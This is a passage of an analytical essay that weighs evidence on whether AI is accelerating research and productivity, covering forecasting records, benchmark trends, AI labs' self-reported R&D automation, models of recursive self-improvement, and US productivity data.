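Many people think forecasters expect too little from AI on tests and too much from it in practice. The 2022 tournament broadly fits this pattern. Participants underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated how quickly industry would adopt two climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air by a factor of at least 30.

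Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* tests predictions more directly, using forecasts that 421 people made around the end of 2024 about how AI would do over the following year. The last column of the table below shows the actual change divided by the change the median forecaster expected, so a figure above 1 means the forecast was too low.

| | At the time | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Actual ÷ expected change |
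|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
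| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.1 |

Forecasts of AI systems' test scores were close on average, but the forecast of AI companies' revenue was far too low. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, since the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. Many forecasters also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most about $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold.

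These forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI. Half of them expected machines to be better than people at every task by 2030. Their optimism probably explains why they predicted test scores more accurately than the expert panels did. Within the group, however, people who expected such machines sooner were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

Revenue is also a limited measure of what AI does in practice, because it shows that customers are willing to pay but not that they produce more. And $30 billion is only about 0.1% of American GDP. *AI 2027* had the same mixed result, as revenue ran ahead of its predictions while the speed-up of programmers lagged behind. Hinton and the car companies made the more ambitious prediction that AI would take over a whole job, and they were much too early. Both kinds of software handled ordinary cases long before they could handle rare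 ones, where a mistake might kill someone.

The evidence suggests that most forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores, that even enthusiasts underestimated its sales, and that people who predicted the end of a whole occupation have been too early. The last finding is based on only a few well-known cases, and nobody has checked a full list of such predictions against what happened.

### How late is late?

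The missed predictions by Simon, Hinton and the car companies are good evidence for expecting AI to miss its dates, as other technologies did. Whether this helps the slowdown argument depends on how long the delay is. The chess prediction took about four times as long to come true as Simon and Newell had said. If forecasts made today were wrong by the same factor, a result forecast for 2030 would arrive around 2042, still within the next few decades, while one forecast for 2046 would arrive after 2100.

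That calculation understates how late AI predictions tend to be, because only predictions that have come true have a known delay. Simon predicted that machines would be able to do all human work within twenty years, and after 61 years they still can't. Even so, a poor record on dates is weaker evidence against large changes by 2060 than against large changes by 2030.

Recent successes on tests do not show that forecasts of explosive growth are right, either. In the 2022 tournament, people who were more accurate over two or three years did not consistently hold any particular view about the risks humanity faces by 2100. Participants also failed to beat a formula that extended current trends. That result supports extending trends as a forecasting method, but forecasters disagree about which trend leads to transformative AI.

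Ege Erdil makes this point in an essay for Epoch AI, published soon after *AI 2027*. Extrapolating the slow fall in workers' share of American income would put full automation a century or more away. He prefers to extrapolate the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. People who could work remotely earn roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide, and Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years at its recent growth rate.

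Erdil expects growth to slow before remote work is fully automated, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. He noted that Nvidia's annualized revenue had been rising by a steady $20 billion each quarter, so its percentage growth was already falling. His median estimate for the full automation of remote work is therefore about 20 years, with a 30% chance that it happens within ten.

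So far the slowdown has not continued. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was $96.2 billion, 106% more than a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). Annualized, the increase is almost $200 billion, about two and a half times the pace Erdil described. One more year of doubling doesn't refute a 20-year forecast, and a reader of his essay objected that chip sales measure what companies spend on AI rather than what they gain from it.

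AI forecasts have been both too early and too late, which is a reason to widen the range of predicted dates more than to move them all later. But the case for later dates is strongest for predictions that machines will take over entire jobs, and most forecasts of transformative AI depend on that happening.

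## Whether AI is already speeding up research

People who expect AI to end the era of incremental technological change think it will speed up discovery, first in AI itself and then in other fields. The earliest evidence should come from the AI companies, since their researchers get the best systems first and know how to use them.

### Longer tasks and harder mathematics

AI systems have clearly become better at research work that can be turned into a test. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes 50% of the time.

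METR first times human experts on its tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it then runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1 and h is 16 hours, the system completes 80% of four-hour tasks but only 20% of 64-hour tasks.

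In January, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of about three and a half hours for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. A later correction lowered recent values by up to a fifth. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and more recent estimates put the doubling time at three to four months.

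The latest time-horizon estimates are unreliable, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against trusting any above 16 hours. The original tasks took people at most 16 hours. Once a model completes most of the longest ones, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the data, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can move the estimate by many hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also points out that the tasks all involve software or research, and AI's abilities differ greatly between kinds of work.

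Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, have risen just as quickly. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest group, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems between those dates, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Nearly all of the improvement is still real, since the 5% score would have been only about 9% without the errors if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly and the rest were equally hard.

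But higher benchmark scores don't necessarily mean faster research. Every FrontierMath problem has a known answer, and a mathematician has already decided that it is worth solving. Researchers have to choose their own questions, decide what evidence would answer them, and notice when an approach has failed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. One of its examples is CORE-Bench, which tests whether a system can rerun a published study from the original code and data. Success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, but rerunning a study is much easier than coming up with one.

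### Two papers, both rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the parts of research that benchmarks leave out. They took the questions behind two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. For each question, an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors to produce a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

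The human experts rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors. But they dropped good ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The AI reviewer built into the setup rejected every draft, often for the same reasons as the human experts, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

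Twelve collaborators made predictions before the experiment. Nearly all of those who described likely failures expected the agents to get stuck on engineering problems, which was too pessimistic. They were more hopeful about the research, with a median estimate of a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan had also argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that progress would be gradual, so the result fits a view they already held. But they published the reviews, and when they gave one of the questions to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways. Newer models may do better.

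Kirgis and colleagues themselves raise a more serious doubt about how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. Some progress comes from improving a number that a computer can check, such as the time needed to train a small model, and agents have already beaten human experts at tasks like that. If most progress comes this way, AI could speed it up a great deal even if it never produces a good conference paper.

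### What the laboratories report

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, with six levels from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level Claude "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. It collaborated on or led more than 90%, but none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

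To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated the work was.

The share of tasks that Claude leads is a poor guide to the speed of research. Suppose all tasks used to take equally long. If Claude did its 26% in no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. If the further 64% on which Claude collaborates also took half as long, research would be 2.4 times as fast. The index would have the same value in both cases, and neither calculation accounts for the time experiments take to run.

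Code output is an even worse guide. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, yet the company reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. Part of the reason may be that people still have to check the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck, which is a weak link of the kind Jones describes. METR's estimate of about twice the historical rate does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's report, because its range is wide enough to include a smaller speed-up.

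OpenAI announced the same month that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor in its research organization. But in the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but the company notes that its computing power had grown significantly. It expects overall progress to lag behind these figures.

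Both companies are measuring themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for this and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Staff surveys also have weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of its models and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

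The companies also have reasons to overstate or understate the numbers, since rapid automation may impress investors but alarm regulators. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says the public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". The evidence may improve, because Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

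### Can the speed-up sustain itself?

AI can make a laboratory faster without starting a self-sustaining acceleration, in which better AI keeps raising the pace even if staff and computing power stop growing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated how close AI research is to that point. They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Acceleration sustains itself if

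return to research × gain in research effort per point × points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. They estimate that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 (one unit on a logarithmic scale) adds about 6.5 points. Each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

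That threshold makes sense because doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which at 15% a point roughly doubles research effort. With a return of 1, research effort must double for the next doubling of efficiency to come as quickly as the last.

The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. That works out to a compounded gain of 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

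The conclusion that AI has not reached the threshold is sensitive to the inputs, as some simple changes show:

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Gain achieved per point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' estimate | 15% | 9% |
| Staff are twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| The whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 points | 15% | 19% |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |

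All three changes are plausible. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also note that human labor is only part of research, so total effort rises by less than staff productivity. But they believe the gain per point has been increasing, and one study they cite puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year. On their estimate, "not yet" is the better guess, but only by a small margin. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

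An acceleration could also stop. If AI is good at improving only one part of the training process, the other parts soon limit the overall speedup. For example, a program that already uses its chips at 50% of their capacity can at most double its speed by using them more fully.

Even a lasting acceleration might be limited to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. They think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, because a computer can quickly check whether a change to an algorithm worked.

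### Steady progress, tripling inputs

AI progress has been fast but steady on Epoch's index. Epoch's September 2026 analysis found that progress sped up in 2024 and has since averaged about 14 points a year. The best score rose 17 points, or about 16 a year, between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later. AI agents became part of researchers' daily work during that time, yet the index rose only slightly faster than before.

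The inputs have grown much faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern for computer chips and crops. If research effort triples each year while efficiency grows at a constant rate, research productivity falls by two thirds a year, compared with about 7% for Moore's law.

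AI research therefore fits one part of the slowdown argument well, because it depends on inputs that can't keep growing at this rate. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers that tripled its staff every year would need 243,000 after five years. If growth in these inputs slows and AI can't take their place, progress will slow too.

But that comparison is unfair to AI research, whose productivity per researcher is falling so quickly mainly because the field is advancing so quickly. With a return of 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much effort as the one before, whereas Bloom and colleagues estimate that each doubling of technology in the whole economy takes more than eight times as much. The slowdown argument also exempts computing, so its supporters can accept rapid progress in AI as long as the results elsewhere remain small.

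AI may be helping even if the index is steady, because progress might have slowed without it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that AI research could start to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration, and that progress can be rapid without such amplification. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep future progress closer to a straight line, since adding more agents and computing power to a problem also adds waste and repetition.

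### Mathematics, enzymes and drugs

The strongest case for AI-led discovery outside AI research comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). They include a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in geometry. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. OpenAI warns that results without such proofs could contain errors.

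A successful Lean check shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, that nobody had proved it before, and that it matters. Reading hundreds of manuscripts will take them a long time, so expert attention could become the bottleneck, as code review did at Anthropic. The total of 722 is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts failed and what they cost.

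If a large share of these results prove new and important, AI will have raised the rate of discovery in mathematics. That would be a major change, but mathematics is an unusually favorable case for AI. It needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof much faster than anyone can test a new material or medicine.

Evidence from biology is weaker. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A Copenhagen research group says it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). If Claude relied on those findings, it may have done little more than help finish other people's work. Finishing such work sooner would still be useful, but one disputed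 case can't show that biologists are making discoveries faster.

In medicine, the pace of progress depends largely on how long trials take. Suppose, using invented figures, that a drug takes four years to find and prepare, then eight years to test on people and get approved. Even if AI cut the first stage to nothing, the drug would still take eight years.

AI could still increase the number of new drugs. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If AI chose candidates well enough to cut the failures to eight in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, though each would take as long as before. Approvals would rise only years later, so current approval figures are weak evidence for either side.

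### The measurement that would decide it

Measuring research productivity would settle whether AI is speeding up research. This means dividing verified progress by the research effort behind it, including the cost of AI. Counts of code, agents or manuscripts omit either the value of the results or their cost.

A laboratory could measure the effect on AI research directly in a randomized trial. Some teams would use its newest model for several months, while others with equal staff and computing power used one five points lower on Epoch's index. Outside evaluators would then compare how far each group had cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. The teams with the better model should achieve about twice as much if each point adds 15% to research effort, or about one and a half times as much if each point adds 9%. Research results are uneven, so the trial would need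 many teams, and a company might not want to deny half of them its best model.

Even without a trial, companies could publish how fast their software efficiency is growing and how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues call for these figures but found no public data on spending on AI agents for research. OpenAI has said the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months, so leaving out spending on agents could make research look much more productive than it is.

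Settling the wider dispute about growth would require the same measurement in other fields, such as medicine, farming and materials. AI could break the pattern merely by halting the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured. If research effort kept doubling every 13 years, the growth rate would then double every 13 years too.

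## Whether AI shows in the productivity figures

A discovery made with AI may take years to reach a factory or clinic, so faster research would show up late in national statistics. AI that helps people do their existing jobs should raise output per hour sooner. American productivity has grown faster since 2022. Every view of AI's future implies something about how fast productivity should be growing by now.

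### The rise since 2022

In his August essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson estimates that labor productivity grew about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. Productivity jumped and fell back during the pandemic, which he thinks was mostly a quirk of measurement. When restaurants close and offices stay open, average output per hour rises even if nobody produces more. A decade at 2.2% would leave income per person 7% higher than a decade at 1.5%. That gain is substantial, but productivity grew nearly 3% a year during the internet boom of 1995–2004.

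US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). A single quarter is weak evidence, since the quarterly rate for American business ranged from −1.0% to 5.2% during 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 was an unremarkable 2.1%.

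First estimates of productivity growth also change a lot. In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its figure for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%. It first reported 2.8% for the last quarter of 2025, but its September tables give 1.6% for a nearly identical measure that includes farms.

Productivity growth is steadier when averaged over longer periods. It has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. But the average since 1947 is 2.1%, so a forecaster in 2019 who predicted a return to the long-run average would have been almost exactly right without knowing anything about AI. The rise therefore doesn't need an unusual explanation.

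Productivity growth has picked up only slightly in manufacturing. It has averaged 0.5% a year since the end of 2019, up from 0.1% between 2007 and 2019 but far below the average of 2.1% since 1987. The boom that followed electrification was strongest in manufacturing, but if AI has begun a similar boom, it started in other sectors.

### Did AI start it?

Syverson thinks the timing counts against AI alone having started the rise in productivity growth. Growth picked up in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, when investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased, which fits the timing better. AI may have contributed later, since by 2025 more firms were using it and spending on AI infrastructure was large enough to stand out in the national investment figures.

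If AI were already raising productivity, productivity growth should have improved most in the industries that use AI most. Syverson tested this with a Census Bureau survey of how many firms in each sector use AI, giving more weight to firms with more employees. He compared each sector's AI use with the change in its contribution to national productivity growth from 2007–19 to 2019–25. A sector's contribution is its own productivity growth multiplied by its share of all hours worked.

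Productivity improved more in sectors that use more AI, but the correlation was weak enough to be chance. Much of the weakness comes from retail, where few firms use AI but productivity growth rose sharply. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles and is much less likely to be chance. Syverson acknowledges that excluding retail puts the analysis on "thin statistical ice". The only reason to exclude it is that it doesn't fit the pattern, and with so few sectors, dropping one or two can change the result substantially.

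Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, made a similar comparison for the San Francisco Fed and found less evidence of an effect from AI. She compared 2024–25, when AI was in wider use, with 2006–19. Professional services, which use AI heavily, increased their contribution more than any other industry, but the contributions of information, finance and education, which also use AI heavily, did not grow faster than before. Her dates suit the question better than Syverson's, which include the pandemic, though two years of data for a single industry can easily mislead.

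The survey counts the firms that use AI but doesn't measure how much they do with it, so a bank that drafts its newsletters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its lending around AI.

### More equipment or better technology?

Li separates the effect of extra equipment from that of better technology in American business, using a slightly different start date from Syverson's:

| Growth, % per year | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
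|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Total factor productivity | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Growth in output per hour has risen by a percentage point, but TFP growth by only 0.2 points. Most of the difference comes from investment and from firms using their staff and machines more intensively. Together these contributed 1.3 points a year, nearly double their earlier contribution.

Data centers are one reason labor productivity and TFP can grow at different rates. Capital has a weight of about one third, so if data center construction makes capital per hour grow 2 percentage points faster, labor productivity grows about 0.7 points faster, even without any improvement in technology. That would be as large as the whole rise Syverson describes. If some of the new data centers are partly idle until they have enough customers, they reduce TFP, because they add equipment without adding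 much output.

TFP may still understate what AI has done. Gordon's objection to subtracting the effect of new machines applies to TFP, and the J-curve would also hold it down for a while. Syverson says in a footnote that the patterns he finds in labor productivity hold for TFP, which does not fit Li's figures well. The San Francisco Fed adjusts TFP for how intensively firms use their resources, which may explain part of the disagreement.

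The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), by Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster, applies a regime-switching model to both measures. The model assumes that the economy is always in either a high-growth or a low-growth period and occasionally switches between them. Within each period, growth varies from quarter to quarter around an average. Because the switches can't be observed directly, the model estimates the probability of each state from how closely recent growth resembles past periods of each kind.

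With data through the end of 2025, the probability of a high-growth period was 57% based on labor productivity and 21% based on TFP. Li's average growth rates for slow and fast periods help explain the gap. Recent labor productivity growth of 2.5% is close to the midpoint between the two rates, 2.4%, so the odds are close to even. Recent TFP growth of 0.7% is clearly below its midpoint of about 1.25%, so a slow period is more likely.

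Abdelrahman and Foerster then ran the model as if it were 1997, leaving out later data. Both probabilities were rising, and the one based on labor productivity was more hopeful, but neither established that a boom had begun, although one had. Economists at the time knew even less, because they did not have the corrected figures that the model used. Daly (2026) recalls in *The AI Moment?* that the official data for 1995 and 1996 did not show any acceleration. Statisticians later revised the data and dated its start to before 1995. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, suspected that productivity was accelerating because firms were spending heavily on computers and telling him about real savings, such as trucks making fewer empty return trips.

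The parallel with the 1990s is a good reason not to treat weak TFP growth as proof that AI has failed. It is much weaker evidence that a boom is coming, because the 1990s are already known to have produced one. To find out how often mixed readings are not followed by a boom, someone would have to run the model at many past dates, including those when people hoped for a boom that never came.

### From a faster task to a larger economy

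Software developers should be among the first to produce more with AI. More than 70% of them said in 2026 that they use it every day, according to a survey cited in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The paper follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their productivity within a year. The executive measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues check before adding them to the product.

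The company reached that level in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising with practice. The team compared each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues whose use of AI had not changed, so it could separate AI's effect from most other changes at the company. Under the strictest comparison, the gain was about 50% rather than 100%. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the gain remains uncertain.

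The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain, and the gain almost disappeared in older parts of the code. Each reviewer also had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and a larger share of human reviews were approvals without comment. But developers undid changes at the same rate as before, so quality had not obviously suffered.

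He and colleagues treat the company as an upper bound because it paid for unlimited use of commercial AI tools and was already unusually enthusiastic about them. Few hospitals or builders could match those conditions.

More work is also needed to turn a pull request into a product that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users may now be using AI privately. The table gives the combined effect of tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

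| What the developer produced | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Software commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. People still have to decide what to build, check it and get it ready for users, and AI has sped up these steps much less. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows. This is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for the whole economy, and it is based on observed use of AI rather than older studies of machinery. Human work in other industries could be easier or harder to replace.

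The gains shrink again once the software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues found that developers have generally launched more new apps since mid-2025 on four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four marketplaces, and a growing share of new apps attracts hardly any users. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need time to find the good ones. The study covers little of the software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable with only a few dozen users.

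Even a 30% gain would be hard to see in national figures. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so 30% more of it from the same people would add 0.6% to output. Spread over three years, that is 0.2 percentage points a year, less than a third of the rise since 2022. This assumes that every developer has adopted all the tools and that the extra software is as valuable as the rest, so the contribution so far is probably smaller.

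*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) gives an older and even smaller estimate. Its dataset of 160,000 developers suggests that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised code contributions by only 3.6%. The dataset was released in January, before this year's agents came into use.

Outside software, more of the evidence comes from people's own accounts than from measurement. Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*, reports a London School of Economics study which found that AI could save people in certain professions up to a full working day each week. If one American worker in ten (a hypothetical share) saved that much and either produced more or went home earlier, national productivity would rise by about 2%. Over three years, that would match the entire acceleration in productivity growth. But in a study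 of 200 employees at a technology company, people who saved time on one task often filled that time with other work, and most ended up working longer. The productivity gain then depends on how valuable the other work was.

The Atlanta Fed found a similar gap when it surveyed about 750 executives, who reported larger gains from AI than the researchers could find in measures such as company revenue. The Atlanta Fed attributes the gap to a delay before the gains lead to sales. Executives who have just paid for a new technology may also be inclined to believe that it is working.

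### What each view predicted

Few of the forecasts give a number for the mid-2020s, and several predict much the same thing.

| View | Productivity growth to expect by now |
|---|---|
| Change stays incremental | About 1.3% a year, in Gordon's 2014 forecast |
| AI brings a new wave | 2.5–3% a year once the wave begins; flat or falling growth is possible before that |
| AI makes growth faster than ever | Close to normal until machines can do most research or other work, then a steep rise |
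| Bottlenecks keep change gradual | Close to normal, rising slowly over decades |

Gordon made the most precise forecast, and growth has been well above it, but he was forecasting an average over decades. Ten years at 2.2% followed by thirty at 1% would still average 1.3%. His bet with Brynjolfsson has a nearer deadline. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year so far, so Gordon wins only if it drops below about 1% for the rest of the decade. He will probably lose, but the bet does not depend on whether AI caused the growth.

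Cowen's guess that AI would add half a percentage point to economic growth looks closest to what has happened, but the acceleration began too early for AI to explain all of it. Productivity growth has risen by about 0.7 points, while a new wave would add 1 to 1.5. A return to the average since 1947 would look the same as the rise so far, especially with firms building data centers at a record pace. The figures are therefore consistent with either another few decades of incremental change or the opening years of a wave.

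The productivity figures don't fit the idea that AI has already broken the pattern of incremental growth. Total output grew by 2.1% in the year to mid-2026, by Li's figures, so income per person grew by less than the 3% ceiling for a leading economy. In Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, growth in income per person starts at 4.2% a year. Syverson mentions boosters who expect AI to add 5 to 10 points a year for a few years, but no such gain has appeared. Today's figures can't test the models of later explosive growth, because those models predict ordinary growth until shortly before the takeoff.

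### How long it would take to tell

Productivity growth varies so much from year to year that a change of trend takes time to detect. Suppose that growth typically misses its trend by about one percentage point in a given year (one standard deviation), and that each year's miss is independent of the last. An economist compares the average of several years with a line halfway between two possible trends. To keep the chance of a wrong verdict down to 5%, the number of years needed is about

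years = (3.3 / gap between the trends in percentage points)²

| Actual trend | Years needed to tell it from 1.5% |
|---|---|
| 2.2% (the rate since mid-2022) | 22 |
| 2.5% (a small new wave) | 11 |
| 3% (a large new wave) | 5 |
| 5% (a break with the pattern) | 1 |

If the trend were still 1.5%, there would be about a 7% chance of growth averaging 2.2% or more over a period as long as the one since mid-2022. The real chance of such a lucky run is higher because economists chose the starting point after seeing that growth had picked up, so the evidence of a change is weaker than the 7% figure implies. Good and bad years also tend to come in runs, so the waits in the table are probably too short.

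Productivity growth of 3% a year from 2027 to 2031 would be strong evidence of a new wave. If growth averaged 2.5% from mid-2022, economists could tell whether there was a new wave by around 2033, but at 2.2% they could still be arguing in the 2040s. A break with the pattern of past waves would be much easier to recognize, because telling a 5% trend from a 3% wave takes only about three years. A single year at 5% would not be enough, since it could be a rebound from a recession.

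None of this would prove that AI was responsible. The most useful additional evidence would be a rise in total factor productivity growth from 0.7% toward the 2% seen in the internet boom after data center spending had leveled off, because extra equipment could no longer explain the rise.
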